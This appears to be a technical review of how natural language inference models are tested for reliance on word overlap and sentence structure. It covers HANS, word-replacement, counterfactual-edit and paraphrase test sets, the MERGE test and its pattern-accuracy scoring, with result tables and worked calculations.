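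The table shows accuracy in percent on the full development sets and on the misleading pairs. DIIN, which compares whole phrases, was among the best of the seven models. The human score is how often one annotator's label matched the official one.

| | SNLI, all | SNLI, misleading | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.2 | 55.3 | 76.2 | 48.3 |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.8 | 45.5 | 73.7 | 41.1 |
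| DIIN | 88.1 | 57.2 | 78.7 | 54.1 |
| Human | 88.3 | 80.8 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Most common label | 33.8 | 43.3 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

ESIM lost 33 points on the misleading SNLI pairs and 28 on the misleading MNLI pairs, while people lost 8 and 2. Unfamiliar syntax is an unlikely explanation because these sentences come from the same corpora as the training data, although the misleading pairs might contain more unusual structures than the rest.

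The drop probably overstates how much the models rely on individual words. Pairs that a classifier gets confidently wrong are more likely to have wrong or doubtful labels, which may be why people did worse on them too. The classifier could also use many cues besides overlap, such as "not" or a pair of opposites. This test therefore supports a broader conclusion than HANS does, namely that the models give too much weight to which words occur and too little to how they fit together.

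The shuffled version of ESIM helps to explain why. Nie and colleagues scrambled the words of every training sentence, yet the model lost only 1.4 points on SNLI and 2.5 on MNLI. Ordinary training therefore does little to make a model use word order. This may also be why the 100 BERT models differed so much on HANS while scoring almost the same on MNLI. Normal ESIM still beat the shuffled version by 7 to 10 points on the misleading pairs, so it had learned to use word order to some extent.

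### HANS scores in 2026

Researchers still use HANS to test methods for reducing a model's reliance on such cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o propose surface patterns in MNLI that might predict the label, each written as a test a program could run. They kept ten that were strongly linked to a label. Then they edited sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured whether a model became less confident in the label linked to that pattern. By this measure, BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both relied on all three that involved word overlap.

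They then retrained the models with several methods, including product of experts, which Rajaee and colleagues had also tried. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs, with standard deviations for the lexical overlap group.

| Model and training | Lexical overlap non-entailments | Subsequence non-entailments | Constituent non-entailments | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
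| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |

The rise from 9.5% to 54.3% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the three runs varied so widely that they give only a rough idea of its size. Accuracy on entailments stayed above 97%, so the gain didn't come from answering non-entailment more often in general, as part of Rajaee and colleagues' gain with the same method did.

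RoBERTa got 80.5% of the lexical overlap non-entailments right even with ordinary training, although it also relied on overlap in the editing experiment. The two results are compatible because a model can treat shared words as evidence for entailment and still reject the hypothesis when other evidence is stronger. The edits may also have affected RoBERTa in some other way, since Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing a pattern can change other properties of a sentence.

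Most of RoBERTa's remaining errors are on pairs where the hypothesis appears intact in the premise. Some of these premises are among the strangest in HANS, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived". Unfamiliar structure could therefore matter more for RoBERTa than it did for BERT, which also failed on plain sentences. Checking this would require RoBERTa's scores on each template, because these pairs also include ordinary sentences.

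Larger models can show the same one-sided errors. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. The models scored 92.0% and 92.8% on a two-label version of MNLI's matched set. On HANS, they got at least 99% of the entailments right but only 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailments.

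Gao and colleagues then trained the models with a written warning not to answer "entailment" merely because the hypothesis words appear in the premise. This raised the non-entailment scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, even though the test didn't include the warning. The small training set may partly explain the original bias, as Utama and colleagues' results with RoBERTa suggest.

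## Paraphrased and edited test sets, where structure and overlap change together

Unlike HANS, most altered tests start from existing NLI problems, called seed problems, which researchers edit to make one or more variants of each. Zgreabăn and colleagues reviewed eight such tests and recorded whether each one preserved the meaning of the sentences, the reasoning needed to label them, their syntax and their word overlap. By their coding, all eight change overlap and seven also change syntax, so a lower score on those seven could come from either change. How much of the drop either change could explain depends on the kind of edit.

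### Replacing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built the only test coded as keeping syntax, described in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis, as in "A little girl is very sad" and "A little girl is very unhappy". Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, such as a man holding a saxophone and a man holding an electric guitar. The rest are 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs.

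People should find the test easy, since Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set. The table gives accuracy in percent for four models trained on SNLI. KIM is a version of ESIM that adds information from WordNet, a database of relations between words, such as synonyms and opposites.

| Model | SNLI test | One-word test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
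| Decomposable attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 32.8 |
| Stacked encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 22.3 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | 5.1 |

Unfamiliar structure is a very unlikely cause, because the models had trained on these premises and the hypotheses have almost the same structure. Overlap is a more likely cause, because it is high in nearly every pair (5/6 for the sad girl) while the right answer is usually contradiction, so overlap bias would produce many errors. The models also did suspiciously well on synonyms, getting between 86.1% and 99.7% of those pairs right, whereas a program that looked the words up in WordNet got 70.5%. Glockner and colleagues attribute this success to overlap.

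But overlap varies little among the contradictions, while accuracy varies widely. ESIM got 96.1% right when the two words were colours and 25.4% when they were countries. It got 40.2% right when no contradiction in its training data had one of the words in the premise and the other in the hypothesis, and 98.5% when at least 100 did. Together with KIM's small drop, this is good evidence that the models mostly lacked knowledge about particular words. Overlap may explain which wrong answer they gave, as it did on Naik and colleagues' antonym test.

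The overall scores need some care, because a model that always answered contradiction would get 87.4%, more than any model in the table.

### Edits that change the correct answer

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to revise one sentence of an SNLI pair so that a different label became correct, while avoiding unnecessary changes. The workers did this for each of the two other labels, once by editing the premise and once by editing the hypothesis. Other workers checked the results, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise.

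Some of these edits leave structure and overlap unchanged. In one pair, the premise describes a young man laughing in front of a grill, which entails "A man is outside". Changing "grill" to "chair" makes the pair neutral, but the hypothesis still shares two of its four words with the premise. Other edits change structure and overlap a lot. Given a premise about students inside a lecture hall, one worker changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which lowered overlap from 2/3 to 2/6.

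The revised premises also introduce a confound that has nothing to do with structure or overlap. SNLI's hypotheses often give away their labels through their wording, and a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on the original pairs. When the premise changes and the hypothesis doesn't, those hints still point to the old label, which is now wrong. A hypothesis-only model must give the same answer as before. If that answer was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revisions. If it was wrong, it is right for exactly one of the two. The model's expected score is therefore

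(100 − 69.0) / 2 = 15.5%

and its actual score was 15.4%. By the same calculation, BERT would have scored about 5% if it had ignored the revisions completely. Its 54.3% shows that it noticed many of them, even though the hints in the hypotheses were working against it.

Retraining also suggests that models rely on these hints. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 8,300 ordinary pairs, then on 8,300 pairs that included revised versions. In the second set, the same hypothesis often appears with all three labels, so its wording is much less useful for predicting the label. Accuracy rose by 20 points on revised premises (from 44.6% to 64.6%) but by only 3.5 points on revised hypotheses.

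Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend label-changing edits for language tests in general. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test item, most with a different correct answer. The paper recommends that the people who built the original test write the edits and keep whatever cues the original contains. A model that relies only on those cues will then give the same answer to the original and a label-changing variant, and get one of them wrong.

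This design avoids both confounds if the edits keep the cues. But it relies on experts to judge whether an edit is small, and the soccer field example shows that a short edit can halve overlap. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and model performance fell by up to 25% on these sets. Zgreabăn and colleagues cite this drop among the evidence on NLI, but none of the ten datasets is SNLI or MNLI.

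Gardner and colleagues also report contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. Even a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each item right would get every item right in only 41% of four-item sets.

The coding also includes Petrov (2025), who edited SNLI hypotheses automatically and trained models further on the variants. According to Zgreabăn and colleagues, these edits preserved none of the four properties and nobody validated them, so wrong labels could account for some of the errors.

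### Changed predictions and lost accuracy

A paraphrase should not change the correct answer, so a reliable model should give the same answer before and after. Verma, Lal and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023), using pairs from RTE, an older series of inference tests with two labels, entailed and not entailed. A language model paraphrased the sentences, and the researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the originals. Crowdworkers then checked grammar and meaning, and the researchers removed 52 pairs whose correct label might have changed, leaving 1,126 comparisons. The table gives percentages. GPT-3 answered from a prompt, and the other models were trained on MNLI.

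| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

Accuracy barely moved because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. RoBERTa changed its answer on 5.5% of the pairs it had got right and on 20.9% of those it had got wrong. With only two labels, changing a wrong answer always makes it right. RoBERTa therefore lost 4.6 points (5.5% of 83.8) and gained 3.4 (20.9% of 16.2), a net loss of 1.2 points, although 8.0% of its predictions had changed.

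Zgreabăn and colleagues report that earlier work found falls in performance of 14 to 30%, citing Glockner, Kaushik and Petrov, and changed predictions on 10 to 16% of variants, citing Verma and Arakelyan. The two ranges measure different things. The edits in the first group of studies mostly change the correct answer or create a new problem, so a model often fails by not responding to them, whereas in the second group it fails by responding when it shouldn't.

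The first range is also too narrow. Among the models trained on all of SNLI, the drops run from 5.1 points for KIM to 36.1 for BERT on revised premises.

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, had a language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept only pairs that the NLI model under test had classified correctly, and only paraphrases that the same model labelled as both entailing the original hypothesis and being entailed by it. Two people checked 100 of the paraphrases and found 99% equivalent to the originals. Across six models trained on MNLI, at least one paraphrase changed the model's answer for an average of 12.9% of MNLI pairs and 16.5% of SNLI pairs.

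These are shares of seed problems, not of variants. If only one of the five paraphrases changed the answer in each affected MNLI pair, the share of variants would be 2.6% (12.9/5). It would reach 12.9% only if all five changed the answer in every affected pair. Accuracy on the paraphrases would have fallen by that much only in this extreme case, although Arakelyan and colleagues call the 12.9% a performance degradation.

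### How much of the variation comes from phrasing

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) offers a better way to combine accuracy with changed predictions. It uses two tasks related to NLI. In one, a model picks the more plausible explanation for two observations. In the other, it decides whether a new sentence, called an update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Crowdworkers paraphrased 1,000 of these problems, producing 7,782 new versions.

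Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a model gets two versions of the same problem both right or both wrong:

consistency = average of θ² + (1 − θ)²

Here θ is the share of a problem's versions that the model gets right, and the average is over all problems. Suppose two models both have 80% accuracy. The first gets every version right for 80% of the problems and every version wrong for the rest, so phrasing makes no difference and its consistency is 1. The second gets 80% of the versions right for every problem, so all of its errors depend on phrasing and its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.

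RoBERTa had 84.6% accuracy and 90.1% consistency on the updates based on SNLI. Srikanth and colleagues show how to use these two numbers to calculate the share of variation that comes from phrasing. The variance within problems is (1 − 0.901)/2, or about 0.050, and the total variance is 0.846 × 0.154, or about 0.130. Phrasing therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in whether RoBERTa was right, and differences between problems account for the rest. The 38% covers everything a paraphrase changes, including words and structure.

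### One paraphrase worked through

A pair from Verma and colleagues' test shows why the effect is hard to divide further. In the premise, the cost of security for world leaders at a G8 summit near Auchterarder "is expected to top $150 million". The hypothesis is that "more than $150 million will be probably spent for security", and it ends with "at next year's G8 summit".

The paraphrased hypothesis reads "At the G8 summit next year, more than $150 million will likely be spent ...", where "at the event" is redundant. The main structural change is that the phrase about the summit has moved to the front. The paraphrased premise also reorders its phrases and replaces "is expected to top" with "will top".

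If we count every token, split off the possessive and treat "$150" as one token, the original hypothesis has 16 tokens. Nine of them occur in the premise: "$150", "million", "for", "security", "next", "year", "'s", "G8" and "summit". The paraphrase loses "for" and "'s" but gains two uses of "the", so it also has nine shared tokens, but out of 19.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Shared tokens / hypothesis tokens | Overlap |
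|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 9/16 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrased | Original | 9/16 | 0.56 |
| Original | Paraphrased | 9/19 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrased | Paraphrased | 10/19 | 0.53 |

If a model answers "entailed" for the original pair but "not entailed" when only the hypothesis is paraphrased, the cause could be the new position of the summit phrase, the fall in overlap from 0.56 to 0.47, the three extra tokens or the odd repetition at the end. As with the gardener paraphrase, the wrong answer alone doesn't show which. Overlap is not an especially strong candidate, since both values fall in the same bin of Rajaee and colleagues' results, but those results are averages and may not hold for this pair.

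Two intermediate versions would help separate the effects of structure and overlap. The first, "At next year's G8 summit more than $150 million will be probably spent for security", reorders the words of the original hypothesis, so overlap stays at 9/16. The second replaces "for security" with "on security" in the original, which keeps the structure and lowers overlap to 8/16. If the model failed on the first version but not the second, structure would be the more likely cause. If it got both right but failed on the full paraphrase, the cause would be the extra words or the combination of changes.

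The second row of the table happens to come close to such a control. The paraphrased premise gains "will" and loses "'s", so its overlap with the original hypothesis doesn't change. But "will top" is a stronger claim than "is expected to top", so the paraphrase slightly changes the meaning as well as the structure.

### Where the coding and the tests disagree

The last test in the coding splits hypotheses instead of rewording them. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) used Llama 3 8B to break 1,000 SNLI hypotheses into atoms, each stating a single fact. They then prompted six models to label the full hypotheses and the atoms. If a model labels a hypothesis as entailed by the premise, it should label every atom as entailed too. If it labels the hypothesis as a contradiction, it should label at least one atom as a contradiction. If it labels the hypothesis as neutral,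 it should label at least one atom as neutral and none as a contradiction.

The models labelled between 82.1% and 89.8% of the full hypotheses correctly, and their answers on the atoms were consistent with their answers on the full hypothesis in 74.4% to 87.9% of cases. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate and GPT-4o was the most consistent.

The table shows how Zgreabăn and colleagues coded these tests. It leaves out LIT, whose coding is mixed on meaning and reasoning and "changed" on the other two.

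| Test | Meaning | Reasoning | Syntax | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues | Changed | Mixed | Kept | Changed |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Petrov | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Verma and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |
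| Srikanth and Rudinger | Kept | Kept | Changed | Changed |

The final row is the hardest to defend. The hypothesis "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee" is neutral given a premise about two young men in a tree, but one of its atoms, "There are people climbing a tree", is entailed. The atom makes a weaker claim than the hypothesis and requires a different inference. Some atoms, such as "The thing people are trying to get is a Frisbee", are also oddly worded, so unfamiliar structure could contribute to the inconsistencies.

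The number of atoms also matters, because a model that got each atom right 97% of the time, independently, would get all seven atoms of an entailed hypothesis right only 81% of the time. There is no agreed way to count atoms. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) used a different method and found only one fact in 89.2% of SNLI's test hypotheses.

Srikanth and colleagues' paraphrases don't always keep the meaning either. The researchers count "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", because the label and the situation stay the same. A model that gets the discount sentence right and the coupon sentence wrong may lack some knowledge about coupons.

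"Changed" is a misleading description of overlap in Glockner and colleagues' test. Each new hypothesis is an edited premise, so there is no original hypothesis to compare it with. Zgreabăn and colleagues themselves write elsewhere that this test partly preserved overlap. Describing overlap as high throughout would be clearer. For Kaushik and colleagues' test, "mixed" would describe syntax and overlap better than "changed", as the grill example shows.

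Verma and colleagues used two labels, as did Srikanth and colleagues, contrary to a note to the coding that all the studies use the usual three. The number of labels affects the results because a model that changes a wrong answer can still be wrong with three labels, but not with two.

These corrections don't undermine the main point that the three paraphrase tests change structure and overlap without controlling either.

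### What free paraphrasing can show

A defender of these tests could reply that people who use a model change words and structure together when they rephrase things, without holding word overlap fixed, and that the model has to cope with both changes. Verma and colleagues similarly argue that robustness to paraphrase is necessary, though not sufficient, for understanding language.

This is a good defence of the tests as measures of reliability, but it doesn't support Arakelyan and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the models have a limited understanding of semantic structure. The models had recognised the two hypotheses as equivalent, which is some evidence of the relevant ability.

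The defence also depends on the paraphrases resembling those people write. Srikanth and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' paraphrases with 7,295 problems reworded by language models. RoBERTa was less consistent on the human versions in three of the four datasets, so tests that use only automatic paraphrases, such as Verma's and Arakelyan's, may underestimate inconsistency.

That comparison is also the closest any of these studies comes to separating overlap from structure. On the dataset based on SNLI, the human paraphrases differed more from the originals in wording (34.4 against 24.1 on a scale of edit distance) and in structure (24.6 against 18.5), and were less similar in meaning (67.4 against 76.3). Any of these three differences could explain the lower consistency. On the fourth dataset, the human paraphrases also differed more on all three measures, yet RoBERTa was not less consistent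 on them.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked at cues within a single sentence. They trained a model on the updates alone and separated the problems it got right from those it got wrong. On the SNLI-based problems, RoBERTa's consistency was 91.4% where the update alone was enough to predict the answer and 84.0% where it wasn't, so the inconsistency isn't just a result of paraphrases removing such cues. But this check doesn't measure the effect of word overlap between sentences.

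None of the studies breaks down accuracy or changed predictions by premise-hypothesis overlap or by type of structural change. Arakelyan and colleagues count shared tokens only between the old and new hypotheses. On MNLI, about 13 of 14 tokens matched on average. If so few words changed, overlap with the premise can't have changed much in a typical pair, though the pairs whose answers changed may not be typical.

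Results by label also hint that paraphrasing does not mainly lower overlap. If it did, reverse overlap bias should make models change correct answers to wrong ones much more often on entailments than on other pairs. In Arakelyan and colleagues' MNLI results, at least one paraphrase changed the answer for 13.4% of entailments, 14.3% of neutral pairs and 11.2% of contradictions. Verma and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between entailed and non-entailed pairs.

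This counts against a general fall in overlap as the main cause, but only weakly, because paraphrasing can also raise overlap. For example, one of Arakelyan and colleagues' premises is "There were beads of perspiration on his brow". Changing the hypothesis from "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face" raises overlap from 1/6 to 2/8. If some paraphrases raise overlap and others lower it, their effects on the answers could largely cancel out in the averages for each label. Sorting the existing paraphrases by whether overlap rose, fell or stayed the same would show whether this happened.

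## Replacing shared words while keeping structure and overlap fixed

A test designer can keep structure and overlap fixed by replacing a word that occurs in both sentences of a pair with the same new word. In the pair "A small girl carries a girl" and "There is a small girl", for example, "girl" can become "boy" throughout. Both sentences keep their structure and length. Overlap stays at 3/5 because the hypothesis still shares three of its five words with the premise, now "a", "small" and "boy". Changing the hypothesis alone would lower overlap to 2/5, and the hypothesis would no longer follow from the premise.

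Zgreabăn and colleagues built the MERGE test this way. The first version, from 2025, used SNLI problems and models trained on NLI. A 2026 revision adds problems from MNLI and two prompted language models. Both versions conclude that models generalise poorly, but this conclusion depends on a stricter way of scoring, since accuracy on the new pairs was almost the same as on the old ones.

### Choosing the new word

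The replacements come from masked language models such as BERT, which learn to guess a hidden word from the words around it. A program makes the variants in four steps:

1. It finds a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences.
2. It hides that word and collects 200 suggestions for the gap from each masked model.
3. It keeps a suggestion if the model finds it more probable there than the original word, if it belongs to the same word class, and if it is new to the pair.
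4. It keeps only the words that pass in both sentences, and puts each of them into both.

If the word occurs twice in one sentence, the same model has to accept the replacement in both places.

The small-girl pair comes from *Minimal Expression Replacement GEneralization test for NLI*, a talk from August 2025 (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025). Hiding "girl" leaves three gaps, two in the premise and one in the hypothesis, and the talk lists five suggested words for each. One list has "boy", "girl", "man", "old" and "dog". "Old" fails because it is an adjective, and "man" fails because it is not on the other two lists. "Boy" and "dog" are on all three. "Boy" passes because it always ranks above "girl", but "dog" ranks below "girl" on one list, so it would need a better rating from another masked model to pass.

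Requiring the replacement word to be new to the pair helps keep the label correct. "Two dogs and three boys swim" entails "Only three boys swim", but if "boys" became "dogs", there would be five dogs and the hypothesis would be false. The rule would still allow "animals", which causes the same problem because dogs are animals. The talk recommends avoiding words related in meaning to others in the pair, but the paper's filters don't check for this, which leaves a small risk of wrong labels.

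### How well the replacements work

SNLI's test set has about 10,000 problems, and 2,222 of them had the minimum of 20 acceptable replacements needed to serve as seeds. Nouns were replaceable in 1,808 seeds, verbs in 506 and adjectives in 259, with some seeds counted in more than one class. Some seeds had far more variants than others, so Zgreabăn and colleagues sampled 20 variants per word class for each seed, repeated the sampling ten times and averaged the results.

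One of them then rated 100 SNLI variants from 1 to 5 on fluency and on whether the original label still held. A variant counted as good if its two ratings added up to at least 9, and 91 of the 100 did. All 100 got full marks for the label, so the other nine fell short only on fluency. For MNLI, 100 out of 100 variants were good on the matched set and 98 on the mismatched set.

The fluency ratings were fairly generous. Under the rating guidelines, "A teenage dog is running in a field near a mountain" gets full marks. Raters also had to assume that the seed's official label was correct, so the 91% doesn't measure mistakes already in SNLI.

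Replacing a word with another of the same class can still change the sentence's structure. In one example from the guidelines, "running" replaces "biting", which gives a premise about a dog "running on a red broom" and a hypothesis about an animal "running a broom". The verb is followed by "on" in the premise but takes a direct object in the hypothesis, and the premise no longer entails the hypothesis.

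Whether overlap stays exactly the same also depends on how one counts it. The program would replace "sleeps" but not "sleeping", which changes the overlap if inflected forms count as matches. About 5% of the SNLI seeds contain related forms like these. For the rest, the method keeps structure and overlap fixed, and no other test of this kind controls both so closely.

### Scoring whole problems

Sample accuracy treats every variant as a separate test item. Pattern accuracy is the share of seed problems for which a model gets at least a set proportion of the variants right. The required proportion is the threshold, written here as t:

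pattern accuracy at t = (seeds with at least a share t of their variants right) / (all seeds)

Suppose a model correctly labels three of four variants of the small-girl pair, giving a sample accuracy of 75%. The seed counts as solved at a threshold of 50% or 75%, but not at 95%.

Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023) introduced the measure in *SpaceNLI*, a test of reasoning about space. They wrote 160 inference patterns with blanks for the people and things involved, such as "if someone threw X into Y, then X went into Y". They filled each pattern in 200 ways from a list of 171 entities, with restrictions to keep the sentences sensible. Replacing a ball with a cup shouldn't change the answer, so a model that understands "into" should get nearly all 200 versions of this pattern right.

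The table shows four of the models they tested, in percent. The two DeBERTa models had different NLI training data.

| Model | SNLI and MNLI, average | SpaceNLI, sample accuracy | Pattern accuracy at 95% | Pattern accuracy at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, model 1 | 91.8 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3, model 2 | 90.3 | 66.5 | 44.4 | 33.8 |
| ALBERT | 90.8 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 36.2 |
| RoBERTa | 90.6 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 31.9 |

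The second DeBERTa model has the best sample accuracy by 6.9 points, but ALBERT does better at the 95% threshold. More of the second DeBERTa model's correct answers must therefore come from patterns it gets right only some of the time. Pattern accuracy is useful for finding such differences but less useful for measuring a drop, because it can be much lower than sample accuracy even when nothing has become harder.

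### A small change in accuracy and a larger one in pattern accuracy

In the 2025 version of MERGE, BERT-base scored 89.6% on the seeds and 88.9% on the variants, and BERT-large did slightly better on the variants. The talk reports somewhat larger drops on an earlier test, which had about 4,500 seeds and 102,000 variants and also accepted words suggested for only one of the two sentences.

| Model | Seeds (%) | Variants (%) | Change (points) |
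|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.24 | 88.72 | −1.52 |
| RoBERTa | 89.86 | 88.50 | −1.36 |
| DeBERTa | 91.38 | 89.41 | −1.97 |
| BART | 91.85 | 89.11 | −2.74 |

These models lost very little accuracy when structure and overlap were nearly fixed. But Verma and colleagues' paraphrases changed both and also barely lowered accuracy, so this result doesn't show that changes in structure and overlap caused the large drops on earlier edited sets.

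The 2025 version nevertheless reports losses of 4 to 20%, which come from comparing pattern accuracy at thresholds of 90% and above with ordinary accuracy on the seeds. A model gets credit for a seed with one correct answer, but to get credit for the pattern it must answer at least 18 of the seed's 20 variants correctly.

A simple calculation shows how much stricter this is. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 20 variants right, independently, its chance of getting at least 18 right is:

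190 × 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9²⁰ = 0.285 + 0.270 + 0.122 = 0.68

The model's pattern accuracy would be 68%, a "loss" of 22 points, even though the variants were no harder than the seeds.

BERT-base scored 84.7% at the 90% threshold. Given its sample accuracy of 88.9%, it would have scored about 61% if its errors had been independent, and 88.9% if it had got every variant of some problems right and every variant of the others wrong. The actual score is much closer to 88.9%, so BERT-base's errors are mostly concentrated on certain problems.

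The revision gives further evidence of this. When models had answered a seed correctly, they got 97% of its variants right. For seeds they had answered wrongly, the paper reports that they got about 80% of the variants right, which can't be correct. With 90% of seeds answered correctly, accuracy on the variants would then be about 95% (0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 80), well above accuracy on the seeds. The 80% is probably the share of wrong answers, which would give an overall accuracy of about 89%, close to what the models scored.

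### Why a 50% matching threshold is not a failure

The revision, which renames pattern accuracy "SV-accuracy", reports the threshold at which a model's pattern accuracy on the variants equals its ordinary accuracy on the seeds. This threshold is about 50% for most models. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that models "fail to generalize to more than around half of the variants".

This misreads the measure. According to the talk, the area under the pattern accuracy curve equals sample accuracy. With 20 variants per seed, averaging pattern accuracy over the thresholds 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% gives exactly the share of variants answered correctly. Pattern accuracy never increases as the threshold rises. So if a model does equally well on seeds and variants, its curve must start above its seed accuracy and end below it, unless the curve is flat. A crossing at 50% is therefore unremarkable.

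Three invented models, each with 90% accuracy on both seeds and variants, show that the matching threshold is a poor guide to consistency. The first has a 90% chance of getting any variant right, whatever the seed. The second gets all variants right for 86% of the seeds and none for 6%. For the remaining 8%, the share of variants it gets right is spread evenly between none and all. The third gets all variants right for 90% of the seeds and none for the rest. The table gives their pattern accuracy in percent.

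| Invented model | At 50% | At 80% | At 90% | At 100% | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread over all seeds | 100 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 12.2 | between 80% and 85% |
| Errors mostly on the same seeds | 90 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 86 | 50% |
| Errors only on the same seeds | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | any |

The first model is by far the least consistent, since it gets every variant right for only 12% of the seeds. But its matching threshold is much higher than the second model's. A low matching threshold can reflect a real loss on the variants or just how the errors are distributed.

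Models got about 3% of the variants wrong after getting the seed right, even though changing "girl" to "boy" shouldn't make any difference. That inconsistency still needs explaining, but the evidence suggests that models lapse occasionally, not that they fail on half the variants.

### Which replacements cause errors

Difficulty seems to depend on which kind of word is replaced. When Zgreabăn and colleagues compared word classes on the same seed problems, variants with new verbs were the hardest and those with new adjectives the easiest. Verb variants had appeared easiest in the early results from the talk, but the seeds with replaceable verbs were different problems from those with replaceable nouns.

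The revision makes the same kind of comparison, using seeds in which at least two word classes are replaceable. At high thresholds, adjectives are again the easiest, while verbs are harder than nouns on MNLI and easier than nouns on SNLI. The order changes at low thresholds. The revision calls verbs the hardest overall, which is reasonable but not very secure. The SNLI comparison of verbs and adjectives uses only 46 seeds, so each seed changes the result by more than two percentage points.

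The difference is probably because adjectives affect the rest of the sentence least. If "small" becomes "happy" in both sentences about the girl, a model can ignore the change. A new verb may need a different preposition or object, as "running" did in the broom example, and that can change the structure the method is supposed to preserve.

The filters also affect scores. The revision compares the ordinary SNLI variants with sets made under looser rules. Pattern accuracy was highest with all the filters, lower with only the probability filter, lower again with only the word-class filter, and lower still with neither. Accepting words suggested for just one of the two sentences gave the lowest scores. Careless replacement can therefore produce a drop by itself. Some of the looser variants are presumably ungrammatical, and others may have the wrong label, so their lower scores don't show that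 models found valid inferences harder.

The results in both the talk and the revision show no consistent advantage for models tested on variants suggested by a closely related masked model. This was a possible concern because BERT's own suggestions, for instance, might be easier for a BERT trained for NLI.

Variants with scrambled replacement words ("boy" might become "oyb") had the lowest pattern accuracy of any set at low thresholds, but the highest at very high thresholds.

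When the shared word is meaningless, a model can use little except the fact that the same string occurs in both sentences. That is enough for the small-girl pair, where any noun would do, but not when the inference depends on what the word means. For example, "running in a field" entails being outdoors, but someone who is "oybing" might be anywhere. If this explanation is right, the model gets nearly all the scrambled variants of the first kind of seed right and most variants of the second kind wrong. Real words have their own associations, which may occasionally mislead the model, so it gets every variant right for fewer seeds. The result fits this explanation well but doesn't confirm it, since nobody sorted the seeds by whether the replaced word's meaning mattered.

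### Word frequency as another confound

The replacement words are less common in English than the originals, although each is more probable in its sentence than the word it replaces. The average difference is about 0.5 on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic scale on which one step is a tenfold difference, so the original words are roughly three times as common. This is presumably because captions often use words like "man" and "dog", which are hard to replace with anything more common. A model that scores slightly lower on the variants might therefore be having trouble with less familiar words, even though the structure and overlap are unchanged.

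The results on scrambled words suggest that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Scrambled words are far rarer than any real replacement, yet models were more consistent on them at the strictest thresholds. But scrambling also removes meaning, and unfamiliarity may partly explain the low scores at the loosest thresholds. Test designers could avoid this question by accepting only replacements about as common as the original word, though this would leave fewer seeds.

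A difference in word frequency between the two sentences can also mislead a model. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared how common the verbs in premises and hypotheses are. In all four datasets, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were on average more common than those in their premises, while the verbs in non-entailed hypotheses were less common. The difference was small in MNLI, where verbs in entailed hypotheses were about 5% more frequent. In Levy/Holt, a test whose sentences each have one predicate and two named entities, they were more than twice as frequent.

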